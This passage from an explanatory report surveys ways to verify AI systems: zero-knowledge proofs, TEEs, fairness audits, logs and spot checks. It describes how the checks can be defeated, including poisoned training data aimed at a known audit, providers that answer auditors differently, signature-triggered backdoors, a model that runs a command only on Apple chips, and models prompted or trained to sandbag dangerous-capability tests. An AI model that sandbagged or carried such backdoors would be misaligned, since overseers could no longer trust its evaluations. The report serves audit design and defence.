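Proving the simplest model's result took about half a second, around 100,000 times as long as the five millionths of a second the model normally takes to run. That is acceptable for a disputed loan, because half a second of computing costs far less than an appeal. The times for MobileNet were flat because the proof tool padded all five versions to the same length. Model size still matters, since a large enough model would need the next length up.

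As with FlashProve, the proof covers a whole-number copy of the model, and the copy's results can differ from the original's by up to one part in a thousand. If the pass mark is 70, an applicant who scores 70.05 on one version could fail on the other. Scaramuzza and colleagues therefore tell engineers to compare the error with the limit that matters in law.

They also describe a "deployment integrity" gap. A bank could prove that results came from its approved model whenever an auditor asked, but use another model for everyone else, much as Volkswagen's cars ran cleanly only during emissions tests. Closing the gap requires attestation of the running service or a tamper-evident record of every question and answer.

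### Proofs of fairness

The refused researcher may accept that everyone faced the same criteria and still suspect that the criteria favour men. One common measure is the demographic-parity gap, the difference between two groups' success rates:

gap = |P(yes | group A) − P(yes | group B)|

If the agency funds 24 per cent of men's proposals and 18 per cent of women's, the gap is six percentage points. This does not establish discrimination, since the proposals may differ, but a regulator might require the agency to explain any gap above a set limit.

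The direct way to prove the gap is to run the committed model on a set of cases and prove the totals. Uddin, Orpita and colleagues (2026) did this in *ZK-SR117* with 32,768 real US mortgage applications from 2022. They split the cases into 32 batches because a single running total became too large for the proof system after a few thousand cases. Each batch took less than four seconds, and the whole set took about two minutes. The proved gap was within 0.0029 of the gap across all held-out cases. A lender just above a legal limit could therefore pass by luck, and a regulator would have to allow for that when choosing the sample size.

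The team found that the software had read a placeholder code in the data as an actual value, which distorted both the proof and the gap. They published their rule for cleaning up the data. An agency that kept such a rule private could change its fairness score by altering the rule, without changing the model.

*FairZK* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) calculates a fairness score from a model's weights and a few statistics about the population, such as the difference between two groups' average incomes, without running the model on individual cases. On one core of a laptop, the proof took 3 to 6 milliseconds for logistic regression and 343 seconds for a neural network with 47 million weights. The paper cites an earlier estimate that proving answers case by case would take about 17 years for a network with 42.5 million weights.

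The faster method gives a much less precise result, because its score is only an upper limit on the gap, and for neural networks that limit is extremely loose. A gap cannot exceed 1, but one income model with a gap of 0.138 scored 98, and a credit model with a gap of 0.014 scored 301. The score fell as a given type of model became fairer, so it can help compare versions of one model on the same population, but it could not show that a grant agency's gap was below six points.

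### When the prover knows the test

Whoever chooses the cases can influence the result. An agency could pick applications on which its model shows a gap of zero, and its proof of that gap would be correct. Even if an auditor chooses the cases, the agency can still influence the result if it sees them before it commits to its model.

Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) showed in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* that a dishonest developer can build training data so that a model honestly trained on it does well on a known audit set and badly elsewhere. One such model was more than 99 per cent accurate in the audit and less than 30 per cent accurate on new cases of the same kind. Every proof would have been valid, including a proof of training, and simple statistical comparisons of the training and audit data did not reveal the manipulation. Six of the nine published certification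 schemes they reviewed were at least partly vulnerable, some only if the auditor used public data.

Their remedy is for the developer to commit to the model before the auditor tests it on fresh cases. Uddin and colleagues' demonstration does not yet meet this standard because it selected cases with a fixed, published string. A version that uses unpredictable public randomness has been designed but not implemented.

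Cheating is even easier without proofs. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) considers a provider that recognises the auditor's questions and changes its answers to them. If the smaller group in the audit has 50 people, changing three of their answers can hide a gap of six percentage points. The paper's defence is to include questions whose answers the auditor already knows. If 100 of 500 questions are of this kind, three random changes would still go undetected more than half the time.

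OATH, a system from *Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness* (2024), audits the questions that real clients send, which gives a provider less opportunity to behave differently when tested. Luck and colleagues judge it resistant to forged training data. It needs an auditor to stay involved while the service runs. Zhang and colleagues cite an estimate that proving would take 115 days for the same network of 42.5 million weights.

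More simply, a grant agency could commit to every application and score in a funding round, then prove the gap over the whole round. Nobody would have to choose a sample, but someone outside the agency should check the number of applications and the record of who belongs to which group.

### Chains of agents and tools

Suppose the agency uses four agents instead of one model. The first checks eligibility, the second searches a database for the applicant's publications, the third scores the proposal, and the fourth writes a summary for the panel. A proof about the third agent would not reveal a mistake by the second. If each of ten steps independently produced complete evidence 98 per cent of the time, the whole chain would have complete evidence only 82 per cent of the time.

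The auditor must also confirm that the text leaving one agent is the text that entered the next, and that the agency authorised the handover. In *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Liu and Yu, 2026), both sides sign each handover, so an agent cannot later invent a request from someone else. All 30 tasks in the paper's local test passed the check, and the signatures raised the average time from 771 to 813 milliseconds.

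Signatures identify who sent an output, but not how the sender produced it. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) describes an agent that has a valid certificate but secretly runs another model and signs the result. Every signature would be genuine, so each step where swapping the model would matter also needs a proof, a trusted execution environment (TEE) or a rerun.

It is not yet easy to verify several TEEs together. According to *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), attestation generally lets one verifier check one sealed environment. If agent A has checked agent B, and B has checked C, the user cannot safely conclude that C is sound without knowing what A and B each checked and when. The survey calls this an open problem. KNOX avoids it by running all the agents under one monitor and covering the whole run with a single attestation. With up to six agents and all its checks on, KNOX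 added at most 0.42 per cent to the running time, not counting the TEE's own overhead. The approach suits a single agency but would be difficult to use when the agents belong to companies that won't share a machine.

*Binding Agent ID* (2025) proposes a zero-knowledge alternative. The proof for each turn would also verify the proof for the turn before, so the last proof would cover the whole conversation. It would include evidence that outside replies came from the websites named in the record.

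Those replies remain the weakest part of any such chain. Suppose the publications database confuses the researcher with a namesake who had to retract a paper. The agents could process that entry exactly as the rules require, and every proof would still be valid. Tools carry a similar risk. *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* (2026) points out that a logged hash does not show that a tool's description is harmless. The researcher needs to see which facts about her the agents used, so that she can correct any that are wrong.

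### What the law asks for

GDPR restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect a person. Where it allows them, the person can usually demand human review and contest the result. The rule may still apply to the agency even if a panel takes the final decision. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it.

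In February 2025 the same court decided the case of a woman who was refused a mobile phone contract because of an automated credit check. It held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles behind the result, and that a complex formula would not be enough. A company that wants to protect a trade secret must show the information to the authority or court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right to an explanation. The law therefore relies on a trusted third party when the information is secret. A zero-knowledge proof could confirm that the company described the model it actually used, but it would not explain the result.

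The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to keep automatic logs and allow human oversight, and gives people a right to an explanation of many decisions based on these systems. Its list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring and eligibility for essential public benefits, but does not mention research grants. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these duties from August 2026 to as late as December 2027.

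None of these rules requires cryptographic evidence. The Act comes closest in its provisions on regulatory sandboxes, where companies test AI systems under supervision. Duddu and colleagues point out that the authority must provide written proof of what took place, but the law does not say how to produce the technical evidence. In the United States, Uddin and colleagues describe bank supervision as an exchange of documents that takes about three months and sometimes includes model weights and customer data.

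Neither team involved a regulator in its tests, and neither did Scaramuzza and colleagues, who expect an auditor to weigh a proof along with the rest of a compliance checklist. A board hearing the researcher's appeal could use a signed bundle in the same way. It could find out within minutes which criteria the model had received, and spend the hearing on whether those criteria were lawful and whether the panel had exercised its own judgement.

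## Judging the evidence and choosing how much to check

Software can check a signed bundle or a folder of proofs, but it returns only "valid" or "invalid". An appeal board or hospital that receives such evidence still has to decide how much to rely on it. The five questions below cover what the software's result leaves out.

### What is the exact statement?

It helps to write the statement as one plain sentence. For a FlashProve certificate, it might be "The whole-number copy of the model with fingerprint *c* scored this token highest after this prompt." The hospital wants to know whether the diagnosis is right, which is a much broader question.

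Allen and colleagues break an automated decision into a person's intention, a program meant to carry it out, the program's input and its output. In their example, the intention is that a car should stop at stop signs. A proof or attestation can show that the program processed a certain camera feed and told the car to drive on, but not that the program would recognise a stop sign half hidden by a branch.

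A dishonest seller can exploit this gap. Jin and colleagues imagine a financial news agent that misleads its readers while giving them valid evidence that its safety filter ran. Kang (2026) gives a privacy example in *Formally Verified ZDR AI Inference* (ZDR stands for zero data retention, a promise to keep no customer data). Software in a TEE could return the right answer while copying the patient's notes into a log that the host can read.

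A proven test score does not rule out a backdoor. In 2022 the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and three colleagues showed how a dishonest developer could use digital signatures to hide one in a classifier. Small changes to an input can encode a signature, and the classifier gives any input with a valid signature whatever answer the developer wants. Someone who can only send the model inputs cannot find an input that triggers the backdoor without forging a signature. The hospital could have valid proofs of the model's score and of every answer, and the developer could still change "malignant" to "benign" at will.

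### Does the evidence cover the system in service?

Kang's group audited six systems that run AI models in TEEs and found nine recurring types of failure. In some cases, verification passed for the wrong model. In others, the check ignored the generation settings or lacked evidence that the main processor and the GPU had worked on the same request. These are gaps in the checking software, so someone could cheat without breaking the chip.

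Operators can also leave the protection off. In November 2026 an attacker gained access to customers' requests at Phala, a company that runs AI models only in TEEs. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) reports that the breached server was running in a bypass mode meant for developers. Phala had been handling 40 to 75 billion tokens a day from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many hosts.

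A matching fingerprint of the weights may not be enough either. *Weight2Shell* (2026), from the security company CertiK, demonstrates a language model that behaves harmlessly on an Nvidia GPU but runs a command on the user's computer when the same weights are run on an Apple chip. The team found a reproducible rounding difference between the two chips, taught the model to request a tool, and then trained a gate inside the network that suppressed the request on the Nvidia chip.

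An auditor who tested this model on the Nvidia machine would have published the fingerprint of a file that was dangerous on a Mac. A zero-knowledge proof about a whole-number copy of the model would use a third kind of arithmetic, so it might not reveal the problem on either chip. CertiK advises auditors to test a model on the hardware it will run on.

*Safety Cases We Can Check Together* (Tang, 2026) raises a similar problem with the "For You" recommendation engine, which SpaceXAI asked Tang to help release. Publishing the weights alone would not have shown which system the company had released. Tang contrasts this with operating systems, where outsiders can often rebuild each component from its source code and compare the hashes.

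The hospital should ask for evidence that identifies the weights, software, settings and hardware together. It should also send a new random number for the attestation to include. Otherwise, the host could reuse an old attestation from before it changed the machine.

### Who chose the test or the data?

South and colleagues' score proofs apply only to the chosen test questions. A developer who knows those questions in advance can prepare for them, as Luck and colleagues' experiment with poisoned training data showed.

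A developer could also run the test on a different model from the one its customers use. Сизов mentions that a company could secretly use a more expensive model to inflate its benchmark results. In a test for dangerous abilities, it would have the opposite incentive and might use a weaker model. Both tricks fail if the developer commits to one model before the test and later has to prove that its customers' answers come from that model.

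Committing first does not help if the model performs differently when it is being tested. In 2024, van der Weij and colleagues prompted GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to do badly on questions about dangerous subjects while keeping their scores on ordinary questions. They also trained models to hide particular abilities until someone entered a password. A proof would still correctly certify the low score. To find hidden abilities, an evaluator needs time with the model and preferably permission to train it further.

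### Is the checking code right?

A flaw in OpenVM shows how one missing check can make proofs worthless. OpenVM is a zero-knowledge virtual machine (zkVM), which can prove that an ordinary program ran correctly. *AI meets Cryptography 2* (Chaliasos and Pham, 2026) describes the flaw, catalogued as CVE-2026-46669. It was in a library for pairing checks, which many programs use to decide whether a signature or another proof is valid. The core proof system was unaffected.

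In simplified form, a pairing check asks whether a computed number *f* is equivalent to 1. Answering this directly takes an expensive calculation, so the library let the prover supply two helper numbers, *c* and *u*, and checked that

*f* × *u* = *c*ʳ

where *r* is a fixed number. This shortcut is safe only if *u* belongs to a restricted set of numbers that cannot affect the answer. The library did not check that it did. A cheat could take any false *f*, choose *c* = 1 and *u* = 1/*f*, and pass.

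This is the same kind of mistake as the unchecked remainder described earlier. A program that used the faulty library to check signatures could have accepted a forged one, and OpenVM would then have produced a valid proof that the program had run correctly. OpenVM fixed the flaw in version 1.6.0.

TEEs depend on the code inside them in the same way. In November 2026 an attacker ran malicious code at NEAR AI, another company that offers inference in TEEs. Its model-serving software, SGLang, had an administrative route that could turn incoming data into running code, and NEAR AI had not set a password for it. Miller reports that reviewers at the app maker teemoon had noted the missing password in August. But they missed that the route could run code and that a fault in NEAR AI's proxy let outsiders reach it, both of which the attacker used.

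### What capable AI does to proof software

An AI system found the OpenVM flaw. Chaliasos and Pham first tried general-purpose models, which labelled several findings critical or high severity, but none of these was exploitable. They then ran zkao, an AI auditor that follows methods written by human experts, for more than nine and a half hours. It returned many findings, and a person picked out the serious one after a quick review. An attacker could run the same kind of search and keep the result secret.

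AI also reduces the time it takes to prove that code is correct. Dalal estimates that formalizing the VEIL paper's main theorems in Lean with Claude's help took one to two times as long as writing the paper. Without AI, such work commonly takes about ten times as long as writing the paper. Formalizing the theorems also exposed an error in the paper, which claimed that one protocol revealed nothing at all to an honest verifier when it could reveal a negligible amount. Dalal says this makes no difference in practice.

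Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach (2026) used AI provers to verify parts of Plonky3, a production library for building proof systems. Lean checks each proof, so an invalid proof cannot pass even if the AI makes a mistake. The approach is also spreading beyond cryptography. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

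Tolmach and Klaus (2026) write in *The proof is in the spec* that the hardest part is now deciding what to prove. Dalal's experience supports this. Claude sometimes reversed the order of "for every" and "there exists" in a definition, which is like confusing "every door has a key" with "one key opens every door". It also defined cheating provers that lacked information a real cheat would have, so a theorem about them gives little protection. Lean accepted these definitions because they were valid mathematics.

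Verification can leave gaps, as it did with SP1 Hypercube, another zkVM. In October 2025 its maker, Succinct Labs, announced a project with the security company Nethermind to verify the system's core components in Lean. In an article for the Ethereum Foundation's zkEVM project, Gunton credits the work with establishing strong security properties for parts of the system, but also lists known limitations and further gaps found later. Lean can have bugs too, and OpenAI has reported some to the organisation that maintains it.

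Capable AI therefore helps most when the verifier is small, the code is public, and people can read the whole specification. FlashProve's Lean verifier nearly meets these conditions. Services in TEEs are harder to verify because they contain much more software, which changes often. Kang's group has begun with two small prototypes. One serves a Qwen model with 0.6 billion weights, and the other proves that a simple program for running Llama 2 cannot write to files.

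### Is the record complete?

Every proof a developer publishes can be valid even if the developer left out results it disliked. Suppose a developer proves its model's scores on 20 samples of 500 questions each and publishes only the highest score. With the 4.4-point margin of error mentioned earlier, luck alone would raise the published score by about four points on average. Tang notes that when a lab publishes a safety assessment, outsiders cannot confirm that the transcript is complete.

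noze writes that logs are the strongest evidence companies can currently offer an auditor from systems in everyday use, but many services don't keep them by default. Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models, doesn't log requests and answers until the customer turns logging on.

Numbering the entries makes omissions easier to find. The provider could give the customer a signed receipt with each answer, showing the answer's number and place in the log. If the hospital holds receipts 4,101 and 4,103 for its account, the provider has to explain what happened to 4,102. Public logs can also preserve attestations from a service running in a TEE, so an auditor can check months later what ran on a given day. Neither method would reveal work on a machine that the provider never declared.

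### The arithmetic of spot checks

Proving an answer with FlashProve takes 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as producing it. Proving one answer in 1,000 would therefore add 7.2 to 9.4 per cent to the provider's GPU cost, assuming the provider proves the sampled answers in batches. At the single-request speed that Razzaq gives, it would add roughly 46 to 60 per cent.

Suppose a host swaps *n* answers and the verifier selects each answer for checking with probability *q*. One swap escapes with probability 1 − *q*, so the chance of catching at least one is

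1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

| Swapped answers | Chance of detection, 1 in 1,000 checked | Chance of detection, 1 in 100 checked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 3,000 | 95% | Over 99.9% |
| *Extra GPU cost* | *7–9%* | *72–94%* |

For a 95 per cent chance of detection, *q* × *n* must be about 3, regardless of the total number of answers. Three thousand swaps would be 1.5 per cent of the hospital's 200,000 answers a year, but only three in a million for a host that gives a billion answers. A large host therefore runs a considerable risk of being caught even if it cheats very rarely, provided that its customers pool their results.

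Whether this deters a host depends on what it gains from each swap. If each swap saves one cent and the verifier checks one answer in 1,000, a single swap loses money on average when getting caught costs more than $10. A host that makes a million swaps would almost certainly be caught, so the penalty has to exceed the $10,000 it saved. Losing a large customer would usually cost more than that.

Suppose someone offers the host $50,000 to change one diagnosis or one grant score. The penalty would have to exceed $50 million for the expected loss to outweigh the bribe. Spot checks deter frauds that pay only in bulk, such as serving a cheaper model, but they are likely to miss a single targeted change or a secret leaked in one answer. For high-stakes decisions, the customer should have every answer proved, or at least have the right to demand a proof of any answer that someone later disputes.

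The host must commit to its complete log before anyone draws the sample. If it knew which answers the verifier would check, it could produce those honestly and swap the rest. If it learned the sample after answering but before committing, it could replace the swapped answers in the log with genuine ones. Customers who had kept their own copies of the answers could expose the replacement, but an outside inspector could not.

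Using the log's Merkle root to choose the sample would also be unsafe. With 3,000 swaps, a random sample has a 5 per cent chance of missing them all. The host could keep altering a harmless entry and recomputing the root until the sample contained no swaps, which would take about 20 attempts on average. The verifier should add its own random number after receiving the root. It should also treat a missing proof as a failure, because otherwise the host could blame a hardware fault whenever the sample included a swap.

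### Choosing a method

The table compares the main methods. The overheads measure different things, so they show only the rough scale of the cost.

| Method | Largest system shown | Overhead | What the checker still has to trust | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proof of an answer (FlashProve) | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion weights, up to 1,024 tokens | 72–94 times the GPU time | Cryptographic assumptions, the verifier's code, the match between the integer copy and the served model | Laboratory prototype |
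| Recomputation (TOPLOC) | INTELLECT-2, 32 billion weights | At most about one extra run per checked answer | Whoever does the rerun, the log, the tolerance for rounding | Pilot, run by the method's developer |
| Secret test in a TEE | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, size undisclosed | 35–63% in throughput, measured on a smaller model | The chip makers, the guarding of the machine, Google's code and verification service | Pilot |
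| Attested safety filter | One OpenClaw agent | 25–38% in response time | Amazon, the filter's quality, outside model services | Laboratory prototype |
| Proof of full training (ZkAudit) | Image classifiers and a film recommender with at most a few million weights | About $4,200 for one small run, estimated | Cryptographic assumptions, the quality of the committed data | Laboratory prototype |
| Proof of fine-tuning (VeriLoRA) | 13 billion weights | About 1,000 times the training step | Cryptographic assumptions, the origin of the starting weights | Laboratory prototype |
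| Sampled proof of frontier training | None | $2–10 million on a $100 million run, estimated | The network taps, the sampling, solutions to 13 open problems | Proposal |
| Power measurement | One H200 GPU; whole data centres only in simulation | No slowdown of permitted work | The sensors, the range of disguises tested | Laboratory prototype |

#### A customer buying answers

The hospital mainly wants to know that the model answering its questions is the one the auditor tested. If the model has open weights, rerunning one answer in 100 would cost about $10 a year and, if 300 answers came from a swapped model, would have a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one. The hospital would have to do the reruns itself or let someone else see the patients' notes. If it also wants to hide the notes from the host, it can use a service in a TEE, but its own software should check the attestation on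 every connection before sending anything.

The hospital cannot rerun a closed model, and FlashProve is still a prototype. But the hospital can ask the provider to commit to the weights and settings, keep a numbered log, and agree to produce proofs when they become available. Proofs of all its answers would cost only about $1,600 a year, so the hospital would not need to sample to save money, although checking them all would take one processor thread about 49 days. Signed receipts are enough for the appointment letters.

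#### An evaluator testing a frontier model

An evaluator with secret questions should use a TEE, because a developer has to see the questions to produce zero-knowledge proofs. The developer should commit to the model first, and the TEE should record every run, including failed ones. Constantin says evaluators could also use FlashProve to confirm that the model they tested is the one the public gets. Proofs of a few hundred randomly chosen public answers would expose a developer that had replaced the model completely.

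The greater risk for this evaluator is that the model hides an ability during the test. No method in the table addresses that, so most of the budget should go to skilled people and deeper access to the model.

#### Parties to an international agreement

Governments that distrust each other should not rely on TEEs alone, because each should assume that the other would open its own servers and attack the chips. Spot checks, like the sampled training proofs, are better for verifying a limit on computation than a promise never to train on a particular document.

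Both sides should contribute to the random number that selects the sample. Each should also write its own verifier from a shared specification, so that a flaw in one program is less likely to go unnoticed. Completeness is the hardest of the five questions here, because neither proofs nor power meters can reveal a data centre that the inspectors do not know about.
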